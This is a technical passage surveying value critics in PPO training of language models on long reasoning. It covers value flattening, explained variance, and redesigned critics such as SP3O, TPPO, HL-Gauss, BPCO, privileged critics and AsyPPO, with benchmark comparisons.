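*DeepSeek-R1* explains in an appendix why DeepSeek-AI expected critics to perform poorly on long reasoning. A critic must predict the reward from the tokens written so far. As responses get longer, the policy more often reflects on its work and may revise or contradict what it wrote at the start, so the early text becomes less predictive of the final answer.

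This argument shows that outcomes are hard to predict, but not that critics are wrong. A critic estimates the value of the prefix, which is the average outcome over everything that might follow, including revisions. If an attempt is about equally likely to succeed or fail, a critic that outputs 0.5 is correct.

Revision can even make the early predictions easier. In the two-route problem, suppose that a policy on route B switches to route A three times in four. The value after B rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the prompt's value rises to 0.8, and a critic that outputs 0.8 for every early prefix is never off by more than 0.1. The large change in value comes later, when the policy either switches (0.9) or stays on B (0.1), and the critic's predictions need to change at that point. DeepSeek-AI reports no measurements of whether they do. Other researchers have since compared critics' predictions with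 direct estimates of the value.

### Predictions compared with sampled values

The reference in these comparisons is the average reward of many continuations sampled from a prefix. With $K$ continuations, the standard error of this average is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, which is at most about 0.031 for 256 continuations.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations at every reasoning step. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, which they fine-tuned on MATH solutions and then trained with PPO on 512 responses per update, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They started the critic from the fine-tuned policy and set λ to 1, so the faults described in the last section, starting from a reward model and using decayed targets, can't explain this critic's errors.

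A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% by the end of training. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to good prefixes. Noise in the reference values explains little of this error, since a perfect critic would still score about 89% on prefixes with a true value of 0.5 and higher on the rest.

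The 65% is less impressive than it sounds because many of the prefixes were easy. Averages of only nine continuations came within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time. An average of nine 0/1 rewards is always a multiple of 1/9, and for a prefix with a value between 0.1 and 0.9, it lands that close less than 40% of the time. Even an overall rate of 70% therefore requires at least half of the prefixes to have values below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many of the critic's correct predictions may come from attempts whose outcome was already nearly certain.

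The team also tested whether the critic could rank alternatives, which matters more for credit assignment than exact values. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. The critic stayed close to the 20% accuracy of random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Since most steps barely change the chance of success, some sets must have been near-ties that no critic could rank. But the nine-sample averages picked the best step with high accuracy, so many sets probably contained real differences, unless the scoring of exact ties favoured the averages.

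The critic's average error also grew as the solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps vary more and require it to generalise. A simpler possible explanation is that values usually start somewhere in the middle and move towards 0 or 1 as the outcome becomes clearer. The error of a critic with constant predictions will therefore grow even if it has memorised nothing. In the original two-route problem, a critic that always outputs 0.5 is right at the prompt and off by 0.4 after the first step.

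When the team raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes responses more varied, PPO diverged, but training with sampled values instead of a critic did not. They take this as further support for their explanation. However, it is weak evidence about the critic itself, because PPO's advantages at λ = 1 include the randomness of the outcome, which would remain even with a perfect critic.

### Why explained variance can mislead

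Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked that their critics weren't simply undertrained. They used *explained variance*, the standard measure of a critic's quality. If $v_i$ are the reference values, $\bar v$ is their mean and $\hat v_i$ are the predictions, it is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}.$$

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0. The paper's critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which the paper took as a sign of good training. Yet the same kind of critic could hardly rank five possible next steps.

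Both results are possible because explained variance pools prefixes from all prompts. Suppose half of the prompts have a value of 0.8 and half have a value of 0.2. In every response, one step raises or lowers the chance of success by 0.15, with equal probability. After that step, the prefixes have values of 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 or 0.05. Their variance is 0.1125, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between prompts and 0.0225 from the step. A critic that predicts only the prompt's value, 0.8 or 0.2, has a mean squared error of 0.0225, so its explained variance is $1 - 0.0225/0.1125 = 0.8$.

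| Critic | EV against true values | EV against outcomes | Predictions within 0.05 | Ranking good and bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.45 | All | Always right |
| Prompt difficulty only | 0.80 | 0.36 | None | Chance |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | None | Chance |

Kazemnejad and colleagues did not split the variance in this way, so this explanation of their result is an inference. It fits their finding that most steps have little effect on success.

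The third column of the table uses a different definition, which is more common because it needs no extra sampling. It compares predictions with the rewards that responses actually received:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

Even an exact critic scores below 1 on this measure because the outcome is still uncertain after most prefixes, so scores from the two definitions aren't comparable.

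Explained variance computed from outcomes directly measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages when λ is 1, because the advantage is then $R - \hat V$ (*Le Critique*, 2026). *Le Critique* also compared an ordinary critic with one that also receives privileged information. Of the tasks tested, Sudoku had the largest difference between the two critics in both explained variance and final reward. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. A negative score means that the advantages would vary less with a constant baseline.

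But a critic can have high explained variance even when the differences between its predictions are inaccurate. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains models to call external tools and credits each segment of a response with the difference between two critic predictions. During training, the explained variance of its 7-billion-parameter critic rose from 0.52 to 0.79 on held-out responses. The paper argues that segment credit is more informative once explained variance is high enough. The example in the table shows that explained variance alone is not enough to decide this, because the critic that knows only prompt difficulty reaches 0.36 out of a maximum of 0.45 yet gives every segment zero credit. If half of the prompts succeed 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, such a critic reaches an explained variance of 0.81.

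### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, where they compared predictions within single responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems, with λ at 1 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. For 64 responses, they estimated the value at every 5% of the length by sampling 128 to 256 continuations per prefix, stopping early if the 95% confidence interval was already within 0.04 of the estimate on either side.

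The sampled values often jumped between one measured prefix and the next, while the critic's predictions hardly moved or sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. They plotted individual responses selected for their large jumps, so those plots exaggerate how often jumps occur. But their comparison of changes between neighbouring prefixes shows the same pattern, with sampled changes spread widely and predicted changes clustered near zero.

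They also measured how well the critic distinguishes between responses, using the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher average prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability rose during PPO training, while the share of the predictions' variance that lay within responses fell. Together, these changes would produce good explained variance but poor step-by-step credit assignment.

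The fall in variation within responses could occur even with an exact critic, because more of a policy's attempts may succeed or fail predictably from the start as it improves. The evidence that the trained critic is wrong is that its predictions don't match values sampled from the same policy at the same stage of training.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in FrozenLake, a small test environment where an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the maze, keeping the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. They conclude that flattening gets worse as the number of possible states grows. But with fixed training settings, the agent also visits each cell less often in a larger maze, so the critic may simply have had too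 little data. This shortage is extreme for language models, since nearly every long prefix occurs only once.

### A penalty on variation, and why it doesn't explain everything

The first cause that Li and colleagues propose comes from the critic's loss. At λ = 1, every prefix of a response has the same target, the outcome $R$. Write $m$ for the average of the predictions $\hat V(s_t)$ over the response. Each error splits into two parts, $m - R$ and $\hat V(s_t) - m$. When we square their sum and average over the $T$ positions, the cross term is $2(m - R)$ times the average of $\hat V(s_t) - m$, which is zero. That leaves

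$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2}_{\text{critic's loss}} = \underbrace{(m - R)^2}_{\text{mean term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\hat V(s_t) - m\big)^2}_{\text{variance term}}.$$

The first term depends only on the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, and it is smallest when they are all equal. Li and colleagues call it an implicit variance penalty. For a single response, this penalty favours flat predictions, because the lowest loss comes from predicting $R$ everywhere.

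However, training averages the loss over many responses, so the best prediction at a prefix $s$ is still its true value. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an overlapping team, proves this by setting the derivative of the expected loss, $2\,(\hat V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s])$, to zero. The decomposition rewrites the same loss, so the result still holds.

The two-route problem shows how the terms balance. Each response has two tokens, the first giving the route and the second the answer. On route A, an exact critic outputs 0.5 and then 0.9.

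| Critic | Average loss from the mean term | Average loss from the variance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Flat (0.5 throughout) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The variation in the exact critic's predictions adds a penalty of 0.04, but their average is much closer to the outcome. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training will favour the exact critic.

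The penalty may still matter when data is limited. A batch of 512 responses with 8,192 tokens each supplies over four million training targets but only 512 independent outcomes. If the critic memorises those outcomes, its predictions move towards 0 or 1 along the whole response, even before the decisive step. To learn which step was decisive, the critic has to compare similar prefixes from different responses that ended differently. Learning which prompts are hard is much easier, because all eight responses to a prompt provide evidence of its difficulty from their first token.

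### Near-identical prefixes

Li and colleagues' second proposed cause is that neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so they provide almost the same training signal. The critic's output layer computes its prediction as $w \cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's internal representation of the prefix and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is

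$$2\,(\hat V(s_t) - R)\,h_t.$$

As long as predictions stay between 0 and 1, the factor $\hat V(s_t) - R$ has the same sign throughout a response, positive if the response failed and negative if it succeeded. If the representations at different positions are also similar, thousands of positions push the weights in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed that nearby positions had similar representations and gradients throughout training, and that the gradients became less similar as positions got farther apart.

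If a critic represents two partial traces almost identically, it would be slow to learn the difference between their values, and its predictions for them would be too close together. Suppose the two representations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, and training changes only the output layer. Gradient descent then reduces the error in the sum of the two predictions at a rate proportional to 1.99, and the error in their difference at a rate proportional to 0.01, so the critic learns the general level of the two values about 200 times as fast as the gap between them. It would eventually learn both if the correct values stayed fixed, but in PPO they change as the policy changes.

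Redundancy is a more convincing cause of these errors than the variance penalty, although the two can act together. Li and colleagues reduced the errors by training the critic on a few widely spaced prefixes per response. The loss on those prefixes still contains a variance penalty, by the same identity, so the improvement fits better with the removal of near-duplicate updates.

### Predicting the direction of a change

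A flattened critic could still be useful if its small changes had the right sign. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base at five points during PPO training, again with λ = 1. At each point, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training prompts. They estimated the value at nine positions in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, by sampling 128 continuations from each position. They then checked how often the critic's predicted change between neighbouring positions had the same sign as the change in the sampled estimates.

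The critic's agreement was about chance level (50.34%) at the first checkpoint and slightly below chance (45.91%) at the last, 400 updates later.

In one example, the policy is solving an equation and correctly writes that $\sin^2 x = 0$ when $a = 0$. It then claims that the only solution is $x = 0$, although every multiple of π is a solution. Between the two statements, the sampled value fell by 0.992, so an attempt that was almost certain to succeed became almost certain to fail, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. In another response, a correct counting step raised the sampled value by 0.430, but the critic's prediction fell.

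The low overall agreement partly reflects noise in the sampled values. The test counts any nonzero change, even a difference of one success in 128, and on changes that small a perfect critic would often appear wrong. In a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard critic agreed with the sampled direction on 51.2% of changes larger than their estimated standard error, compared with 50.5% of all nonzero changes. Some noise remains in these larger changes, so the best achievable score is below 100%, but a critic that detected most of the large changes should have done considerably better than 51%.

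The fixed-policy test also shows that the critic's poor predictions during PPO aren't only due to it lagging behind the changing policy, since agreement was still at chance with the policy frozen. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, a loss designed for probabilities, gave 50.7% agreement, so the choice of loss made little difference.

The decline to 45.91% is harder to interpret. The test leaves out intervals where the sampled value did not change, and these became more common during training. The number of intervals counted fell from 2,765 to 1,991 out of 4,096, so the first and last figures describe different kinds of interval. If the 1,991 intervals were independent, 45.91% would be more than three standard errors below 50%, but many come from the same response or prompt, which makes the true uncertainty larger. The result is good evidence that training did not improve the critic's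 ability to tell whether the value rises or falls, but weaker evidence that training made it worse.

These measurements were all made on mathematics, with standard PPO critics for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Larger critics with long pretraining, like those in VC-PPO and VAPO, may do better.

### What the errors cost

At λ = 1, a critic's errors make the gradient noisier but don't bias it, because the predictions serve only as a baseline. In the response about $\sin^2 x$, an exact critic would output nearly 0 after the false claim, so the tokens after it would get almost no weight when the attempt failed. If the critic's prediction doesn't fall, all of those tokens get a negative advantage, even though the attempt was already almost certain to fail. The effect of these errors on the gradient averages out over many responses but adds noise in a single batch.

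The amount of noise depends on how much individual steps matter. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the mean squared advantage after the decisive step is 0.16 for the critic that knows only prompt difficulty and 0.1375 for an exact critic, which is 14% lower. In the two-route problem, where a single step decides nearly everything, the figures are 0.25 and 0.09. In both cases, a critic that has learned only prompt difficulty provides what GRPO gets by averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, but it requires a second network.

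Li and colleagues add that PPO's clipped objective weakens the guarantee of an unbiased gradient. After the first gradient step on a batch, an error in the critic can change the sign of an advantage and therefore which part of the objective applies. With 0/1 rewards, the sign can change only if a prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1 or if the code shifts the advantages afterwards. Within that range, $R - \hat V$ is never negative for a correct response and never positive for a wrong one. Kazemnejad and colleagues shifted the advantages by normalizing each batch to a mean of zero, a common practice.

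When λ is below 1, the critic's errors also bias the gradient, because differences between its predictions become part of the advantage. At λ = 0, the tokens between the two statements about $\sin^2 x$ would receive advantages that add up to +0.036 instead of about −0.99, so training would make the false claim slightly more likely. At λ = 1, those tokens would at least share the penalty for the wrong answer. Consistent with this, Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best.

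By contrast, Yuan and colleagues got their best results in VC-PPO with the actor's λ slightly below 1. If the gain over λ = 1 was real, their pretrained critic presumably tracked changes in value better than the critics measured here.

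## Value models redesigned for long responses

VC-PPO and VAPO changed how long the critic trains and which targets it learns from. They kept the critic as a network about the policy's size that reads the same text, outputs an unrestricted number and learns from every token. Researchers have since tried changing each of these features. Most of their experiments use λ = 1 for the policy, where the only benefit of a better critic is a less noisy gradient.

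### Training on a few positions

Li and colleagues, who described value flattening, responded with sparse proximal policy optimization (SP3O), which changes only the critic's loss. The standard loss compares the critic's prediction with the outcome at every token. SP3O compares them at three prefixes, which end 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, and adds a fourth at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value for every prefix.

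The team compared each critic's predictions with sampled values, after subtracting each response's average from both so that only changes within the response counted. SP3O's mean squared error was 36% lower than PPO's 30% of the way through the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. SP3O trains on these positions, so the figures don't measure its accuracy between them. The team also compared each critic with values sampled from its own policy, and one policy's values may be easier to predict than the other's.

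The trained policies scored as follows, in percent. The last column averages six tests of general reasoning.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad-Bench | Maths average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, untrained | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 25.1 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| PPO | 17.5 | 19.9 | 14.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 42.8 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 52.0 |
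| GRPO | 17.2 | 16.2 | 10.1 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 45.7 | 43.6 | 39.3 | 56.4 |
| SP3O | 23.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 45.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 7.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 38.2 |
| PPO | 30.2 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 72.2 | 86.3 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 28.5 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 73.8 | 85.3 | 52.1 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| SP3O | 33.9 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 47.4 | 54.5 | 50.5 | 66.4 |

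SP3O outscores GRPO on mathematics by 6.3 points with the smaller model and 2.6 points with the larger one. The team trained GRPO on the same problems but does not report tuning it separately.

The ablations make it less clear why SP3O works. With three randomly chosen positions, the smaller model scored 36.6, a point below ordinary PPO. That result makes sense if using fewer positions has no benefit of its own. The average squared error at three random positions has the same expected value as the average over the whole response, so random selection leaves the critic's expected update unchanged, apart from giving long and short responses equal weight.

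Random positions are also rarely near-duplicates. If three positions are chosen at random, the closest two are on average an eighth of the response apart, which is hundreds of tokens in a long solution. This weakens the explanation, which seemed fairly plausible in the last section, that SP3O helps by removing near-identical updates.

The choice of positions seems to matter more. Training at 20%, 50% and 80% scored 44.7, close to the standard version's 45.6. Both schedules skip the start of the response, where the outcome is most uncertain and the targets are noisiest. Schedules with three, four or eight positions beat those with 16 or 64, whose scores dropped towards PPO's, though results varied noticeably between runs. The extra position at 95% raised the score from 44.1 to 45.6 and cut repetition in the outputs from 18.3% to 1.1%.

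### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic builds its predictions. Their method, tracking-value PPO (TPPO), starts from Bayes' rule. After the policy writes token $y_t$, the new value is the probability of success given the old prefix and that token:

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)$ is how often the policy writes this token in continuations that end in success. The probability of failure, $1 - V(s_{t+1})$, has the same form with $R=0$. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

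$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

Each token adds a number to the log-odds of success. In the two-route problem, 90% of successful responses pick route A and only 10% of failed ones do. Picking A therefore multiplies the odds of success by 9, from 1 to 9, and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

In TPPO the network outputs a number $f(s_i)$ at every position. The critic adds these up and converts the sum to a probability:

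$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The outcome is still the only target. The number at each position affects every later prediction, so its gradient sums the errors $\hat V(s_t) - R$ from that position to the end. The learned numbers need not equal the true log-ratios, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Summing the numbers only changes what the network learns easily. An ordinary critic with the same function $\sigma$ at its output could represent the same predictions, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones.

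On the same seven mathematics benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, with eight responses per prompt in training, the average scores were:

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | VAPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. With one response per prompt, it gained 7.5 points on the 8B model. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, it beat PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9. The team also trained Qwen3.5-9B on scientific coding, where TPPO averaged 7.0 points higher than PPO. Nearly half of that gain came from one benchmark on which PPO left the model worse than before training. The scientific coding experiment did not include a GRPO run.

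### What else could explain TPPO's gains

TPPO's critic tracks changes in value better, but the improvement seems too small to explain gains of this size. With the policy frozen, it correctly predicted the direction of 52.71% of nonzero changes in value, compared with 50.70% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. For changes larger than their estimated standard error, the figures were 53.94% and 51.14%. During training the gap grew to 6.8 points, but mainly because PPO's critic had dropped below chance. TPPO's critic was still correct about 52.7% of the time at the last checkpoint.

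Wang and colleagues also checked how often the critics' advantages had the same sign as advantages computed from sampled values. TPPO did much better, but this seems to reflect the responses more than the critic. If all 128 continuations from a prefix end like the original response, the sampled advantage is exactly zero, and a critic's small positive or negative advantage counts as wrong. PPO's policy produced more of these settled prefixes. The gain in sign agreement closely follows the difference between the two policies in how often the sampled value changed at all:

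| Policy updates | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPPO's gain in advantage sign agreement (points) | 1.8 | 15.3 | 16.6 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| TPPO's extra share of intervals with a changed value (points) | 1.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

The critic's outputs also suggest that it doesn't detect decisive steps. Wang and colleagues report that the log-odds it assigned to the bare prompt averaged −0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so it gave nearly every prompt a value of about 0.49, however hard it was. Each later token added −0.0005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A mistake that cuts the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1 should lower the log-odds by 4.4, but it would take more than 1,600 tokens, each one standard deviation below the average, to produce that drop.

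These predictions must therefore drift slowly, on average downwards. After 4,000 tokens, the average contribution alone would lower the prediction from 0.49 to 0.10. A prediction that falls this way could be a useful baseline even if it didn't reflect the quality of the steps. Training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, so very long attempts were probably more likely to fail. A low prediction late in a long failed attempt keeps the advantages there small, which would make updates gentler. Wang and colleagues did observe smaller policy gradients and a slower loss of variety in the policy's choices. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it could be tested by comparing TPPO with a baseline that depends only on the prompt and the token's position.

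The PPO and GRPO runs may also have been weak. Li and colleagues started from the same 8B model, with nearly the same score before training, and their ordinary PPO reached 48.5, above TPPO's 45.9. They used different training problems, so the comparison isn't exact, but it's still unclear whether TPPO would improve on a well-tuned GRPO or PPO run.

### Treating value prediction as classification

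Part of TPPO's gain comes from its cross-entropy loss. When Wang and colleagues gave an ordinary PPO critic this loss, the policy improved, though not to TPPO's level. When they gave TPPO a squared-error loss, it deteriorated early in training. A likely reason is that squared error, applied after the function $\sigma$, produces very little gradient when the critic is confidently wrong. The gradient with respect to the summed log-odds is $\hat V - R$ for cross-entropy and $2(\hat V - R)\,\hat V(1-\hat V)$ for squared error. If the critic predicts 0.99 for a response that fails, the gradient is 0.99 with cross-entropy but only about 0.02 with squared error.

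Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Start Classifying*, trained the critic with a loss called HL-Gauss. The critic divides the range of possible rewards into bins and outputs a probability for each. The training target is a bell-shaped histogram around the actual reward, so nearby bins also get some of the probability. PPO then uses the average of the bins' positions, weighted by the critic's probabilities, as it would any other value estimate.

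Training with the HL-Gauss critic beat both PPO and DAPO on mathematics, mathematics with tools, and question answering with a search engine, using Qwen models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. Unlike many critic papers, this one compares its method with a strong critic-free method, DAPO. Zhou and colleagues also tried a critic with only two bins, success and failure, and one with the same number of outputs as HL-Gauss. Neither control fully explained the improvement. On reasoning prefixes, the HL-Gauss critic gave better value estimates and lower-variance advantages.

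*Beyond Scalar Critics* proposes a related critic that predicts a whole distribution of rewards, on the grounds that a single number hides the distribution's tails. But with 0/1 rewards, the probability of success already determines the whole distribution. An ideal critic would gain nothing from the extra outputs, so any benefit must come from easier training. Zhou and colleagues take the same view of HL-Gauss. They claim that it improves optimization and calibration in practice, and don't dispute that squared error has the right target.

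### Keeping values and advantages in range

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the faults that make critic training unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already sometimes solve. A sound method should bring the reward on such a small set close to 100%, so a failure points to a fault in the optimization. They changed one part of the method at a time and tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 as well.

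Ordinary PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. Changing the clipping rule fixed this, so the critic was not the only cause of the collapse. PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20%, so a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. The replacement, DPPO, allows every token the same absolute change in probability. Training became unstable again when λ was lowered to 0.99, a setting kept as a stress test for the critic.

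The next fault was the critic's output. A linear layer can output any number, and with rewards of 0 and 1 the critic often predicted values outside that range. Qi and colleagues passed its output $u$ through an arctangent:

$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan u\right).$$

This keeps every prediction between the lowest and highest possible reward. Training became stable, and the reward approached 1.

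They then trained the critic on the actual outcome (λ = 1) and left the policy's λ at 0.99. Rewards became more stable and rose faster. Only the critic's target changed, a comparison missing from the VC-PPO tables. Explained variance can also mislead when it is measured against bootstrapped targets. It quickly approached 1 while policy training was still unstable. Those targets consist largely of the critic's own predictions, so they are easy to match whether or not they are right.

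Another change was to stop normalizing the advantages in each batch. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic predicts 0.99. The advantages are +0.01 for a success and −0.99 for a failure, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so normalization multiplies them by ten. At a success rate of 99.99%, it would multiply them by a hundred. The updates should shrink as the policy approaches a perfect success rate, but normalization keeps them large and amplifies the remaining noise. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same and AIME accuracy held up better.

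When λ = 1, bounding the critic's output and using raw advantages together prevent the critic's errors from giving a correct response a negative advantage.

For the policy's λ, the team used VAPO's length-dependent formula but with α = 0.4 instead of 0.05. The real reward then has a weight of about 0.08 at the first token of a long response. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline in this way, but learning was slower. *Le Critique* reports a similar result on logic puzzles, where lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the policy's reward. At that λ, the reward has a weight of 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token response. Both results fit the earlier suggestion that a policy λ slightly below 1 helps once the critic's own targets are sound.

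Qi and colleagues compared the full method (BPCO) with GRPO. The GRPO runs used 16 responses per prompt, omitted the usual division by the group's standard deviation, and matched BPCO's clipping rule and total number of responses. On 40,300 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO achieved higher training reward and AIME accuracy. They also ran both methods on DAPO-Math-17k with two larger models that activate about 3 billion parameters per token. BPCO beat GRPO with Qwen3-30B-A3B and roughly matched it with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. In all these tests, BPCO also did better than a critic baseline that used VC-PPO's separate λ values and VAPO's length formula but lacked BPCO's bounded output and raw advantages.

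When the team removed the output bound from a good run on the large problem set, learning slowed and AIME accuracy fell. Restoring normalization did only slight harm, perhaps because the policy was still far from solving every problem.

The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the critic's effect, though. BPCO drew one response per prompt, so each of its updates covered 16 times as many different problems as GRPO's. The comparison also excludes the computation and memory the critic requires.

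### Showing the critic what the policy can't see

A critic is needed only during training, so its input can include information that the policy won't have when people use it. In *Le Critique*, researchers at Mistral AI and elsewhere call this a privileged value function. They state a condition under which it adds no bias to the gradient. Write $c$ for the extra information and $b(s_t, c)$ for the critic's prediction. If $c$ is independent of the next token given the prefix, the expectation splits into a product:

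$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t, c)\, z_t \mid s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t, c) \mid s_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_t \mid s_t\big] = 0,$$

because the average score $z_t$ at a prefix is zero. A reference solution meets the condition, and so do the other responses to the same prompt with their rewards. The response's own later tokens, reward or checker feedback do not. If the critic could see the reward it was meant to predict, it would learn to output $R$, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. As with any imperfect critic, the guarantee holds only at λ = 1.

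Extra information, whether the reference solution or other responses, helps the critic in *Le Critique* because real critics have limited ability. To judge a move in a Sudoku, an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle, whereas one with the finished grid only has to compare. *Le Critique* justifies the method by arguing that more information can't make an ideal predictor worse, but in its experiments the information wouldn't make an ideal critic better either. The prompt already determines the reference solution, and the policy samples the other responses independently, so neither changes the value of a prefix.

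The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on three kinds of task, with the same policy settings for every baseline:

| Task | Extra information for the critic | Responses per prompt | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles) | Correct answer | 1 or 8 | 8,192 |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | The three other responses and their rewards | 4 | 8,192 |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Solved grid | 4 | 32,768 |

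The privileged critic led to the highest reward in all four settings, averaged over two or three runs each. The ordinary critic did better than GRPO's group mean on Reasoning Gym, slightly worse on CodeIO and clearly worse on Sudoku. With the extra information, the critic also did better than the group mean on CodeIO and Sudoku. The CodeIO result may be the most widely useful, since other responses are available for any task that uses groups.

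In the GRPO comparison, both methods used the same number of responses, but the critic used extra computation and the groups were fairly small. The scores are training rewards, not accuracy on held-out tests.

Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic privileged information can encourage overfitting. When they trained on 1,460 problems, a critic with the reference answers made the training reward rise faster, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then fell. On 40,300 problems, the reference answers improved both learning speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped modestly, although only 7,300 of those problems had them.

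BPCO was also tested on open-ended prompts, where another model graded each response against a list of criteria. Showing the critic these criteria raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. BPCO learned faster than GRPO on this task, but GRPO eventually caught up.

### Using smaller critics

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the critic needs to be as large as the policy. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic could usefully train an 8-billion-parameter policy, but the policy performed worse than one trained with a full-sized critic. Averaging the predictions of two small critics barely helped at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same responses, so their predictions were nearly identical.

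To make its two critics differ, AsyPPO trains each on a different half of the responses to every prompt. PPO then uses the average of their predictions. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter policy, two critics gave a clear improvement over one, while four or eight added little. Making the critics larger continued to help.

The paper's pseudocode updates the two critics on a batch before computing that batch's advantages. By then, one critic has already trained on the reward of the response being scored, which breaks the baseline rule. Because the data is divided between the critics, a simple fix is to score each response only with the critic that didn't train on it.

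Compared with a full-sized critic, AsyPPO reduced peak memory by 20% and saved about 20 seconds per training step, only 2 to 3% of the roughly 800 seconds each step took. Memory is therefore the better reason to use small critics. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer take about 224 GB, while two 1.7-billion-parameter critics and their optimizers take about 54 GB.

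A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed to provide useful guidance to a 14-billion-parameter policy, but AsyPPO with two critics of that size worked. Two 4-billion-parameter critics did best, beating GRPO by about 3 points on average across four mathematics benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ran GRPO with settings recommended in earlier work.

It is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the critics' predictions, because AsyPPO also changes the policy's loss in two ways:

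- It ignores the advantages at the 20% of prefixes where the critics agree most. In one test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised accuracy by about 6 points.
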